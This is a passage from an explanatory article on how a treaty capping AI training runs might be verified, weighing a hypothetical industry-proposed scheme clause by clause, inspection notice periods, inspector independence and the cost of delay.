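One trial would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the visitors caught 18 of 20 violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even if they caught all 20, the true rate might be as low as 86%.

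The two labs would also both want an easy test, since each would like to pass and neither would gain from showing that governments need something more intrusive. If their method was the only one with results when negotiations began, it could become the standard by default, even if it was weak against a state trying to cheat or did not work on Chinese chips. To prevent that, the labs should publish their failures as well as their successes and let foreign experts try to defeat the method. Negotiators should treat it as provisional until other companies have repeated the trial on different hardware.

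A trial between two American companies might not persuade China. Egan recalled that when China held up Australian lobsters in 2020, saying they contained traces of metal, Australia tested them and announced that they were fine, but this made no difference. Egan wants experts from other countries involved because they are harder to dismiss as biased.

The closest precedent was a joint experiment between governments. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle a dispute over how to verify a limit on the size of such explosions. The two countries agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990.

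### A joint proposal, clause by clause

Suppose a treaty will cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and a lab, a chipmaker and a cloud provider offer negotiators a complete verification scheme. Most of the clauses in this hypothetical scheme resemble things companies have already sought or offered.

| Clause | What the lab gains | What the chipmaker gains | What the provider gains | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
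| Owners declare every chip monthly, and chip firms open their sales records | A check on rivals | The same duty for foreign competitors | Little extra work | Accept |
| Sites with under 5,000 chips are exempt | An unwatched research cluster | Sales to small sites | Less paperwork | Amend |
| Chips report their location through the chipmaker's software | Fewer visits | A guaranteed market | Fewer visits | Amend |
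| No chip may have a remote off switch | No foreign shutdowns | Customers' trust | No foreign shutdowns | Accept |
| Inspectors see original logs only in a neutral data center | Protected secrets | Demand for secure chips | Customers' trust | Amend |
| A provider's certificate that a cluster only ran finished models is final | No inspection of that cluster | Sales of attestation features | A new product | Reject |
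| Inspectors give 14 days' notice | Time to prepare | Little | Fewer idle chips | Amend |
| Labs choose and pay inspectors from an industry list | Friendly inspectors | A say in the list | A say in the list | Reject |
| The cap stays fixed for ten years | More ability from the same computing | Predictable demand | Predictable demand | Amend |

The two clauses that negotiators should accept help both the companies and the inspectors. Serial numbers and sales records come from different firms, so inspectors could catch a false entry in one by checking it against the other. The ban on off switches would not hinder inspectors, because they need to count chips, not disable them.

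As shown earlier, a 5,000-chip exemption would let a single site break the cap. Negotiators should count all of an owner's chips together and lower the exemption to 500. They could allow the chipmaker's tracking software for two years if inspectors receive the raw timing data and the specification is public. After that, any product that met the accuracy target would qualify.

The clause on logs looks reasonable except for its timing. Nobody has built a neutral data center for this purpose, so inspectors might see no original logs for years. Until one opens, they should be able to read randomly chosen logs at the lab, without taking copies.

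The 14-day notice period is the cleverest clause because it would give a lab time to almost finish a run as large as the cap allows, and start deleting the evidence, before inspectors arrived. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a cluster of 20,000 chips could carry out 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 14 days. With 48 hours' notice, it could do about 14% of that. The provider has a fair complaint about idle chips, but the common fund could compensate it for any that inspectors stop.

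Negotiators should reject the certificate because it would replace the evidence with the provider's opinion, though inspectors could still use it as a lead. The clause on choosing inspectors would recreate the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The cap would become about a thousand times as permissive in ten years, so it should be reviewed every year.

The companies may reply that the package is all or nothing. The invented figures used earlier for the three companies can be used to test that claim. The lab should still sign, because protecting the logs halves its risk of leaks and leaves it with gains of $470 million against losses of $350 million. The chipmaker would need something the proposal did not include, such as permission to export verifiable chips to more countries, which would leave it $220 million ahead, enough to absorb the loss of a monopoly on tracking. The provider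 would support the amended scheme only if inspections were quick, and then by just $20 million, so its threat to walk away is the one to take seriously. Negotiators could offer it shorter visits, but not the certificate.

### Ignorance and delay

Inspectors who are strictly independent of industry may not understand what they see. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face gave an example, reported by EconoTimes. An evaluator who tests a model by itself can miss what it can do with the right software around it, and a weaker model with better software may beat a stronger one. Inspectors can't learn such things entirely from outside the industry.

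Negotiators and inspectors can learn from industry experts without giving them a vote. Company engineers could teach courses, answer questions during a visit and point out mistakes in a draft report, with their comments on the record. The inspectorate could also hire former lab staff and keep them away from their old employer for a few years. Perhaps 50 engineers work on AI verification worldwide, so a rule against hiring anyone with industry ties would leave almost nobody to hire.

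Delay is harder to address. Fist said many people at frontier labs expected AI to be able to design its own successors within 18 months, while verifiable chips would take at least two years to become common. Egan warned against letting the pursuit of a perfect solution get in the way of a good one.

Suppose a scheme that companies have weakened could start now and catch 30% of violations, while a better one would take 18 months longer and catch 60%. If somebody tries to cheat once a year, the weak scheme would catch an average of 1.5 violations over five years, and the better one 2.1. Over any period shorter than three years, the weak scheme would catch more. Starting with the weak scheme and replacing it after 18 months would catch the most, about 2.6 over the five years.

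A weak interim verification scheme works only if a better one replaces it, and companies that profit from the weak scheme will want to keep it. The concessions to them should therefore expire on a fixed date. For example, if a chipmaker's verification software had no approved competitor after two years, the treaty could fall back on inspectors counting chips by hand. The companies would like that even less than the better scheme, so they would have a reason to help finish it.

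A weak verification scheme is worth having only if governments keep up their own intelligence work. Cotra urges patience because labs' claims about safety are still too vague to verify. That is a strong argument against rushing into a treaty on safety practices, but a much weaker one against counting chips, because inspectors already know what to look for.
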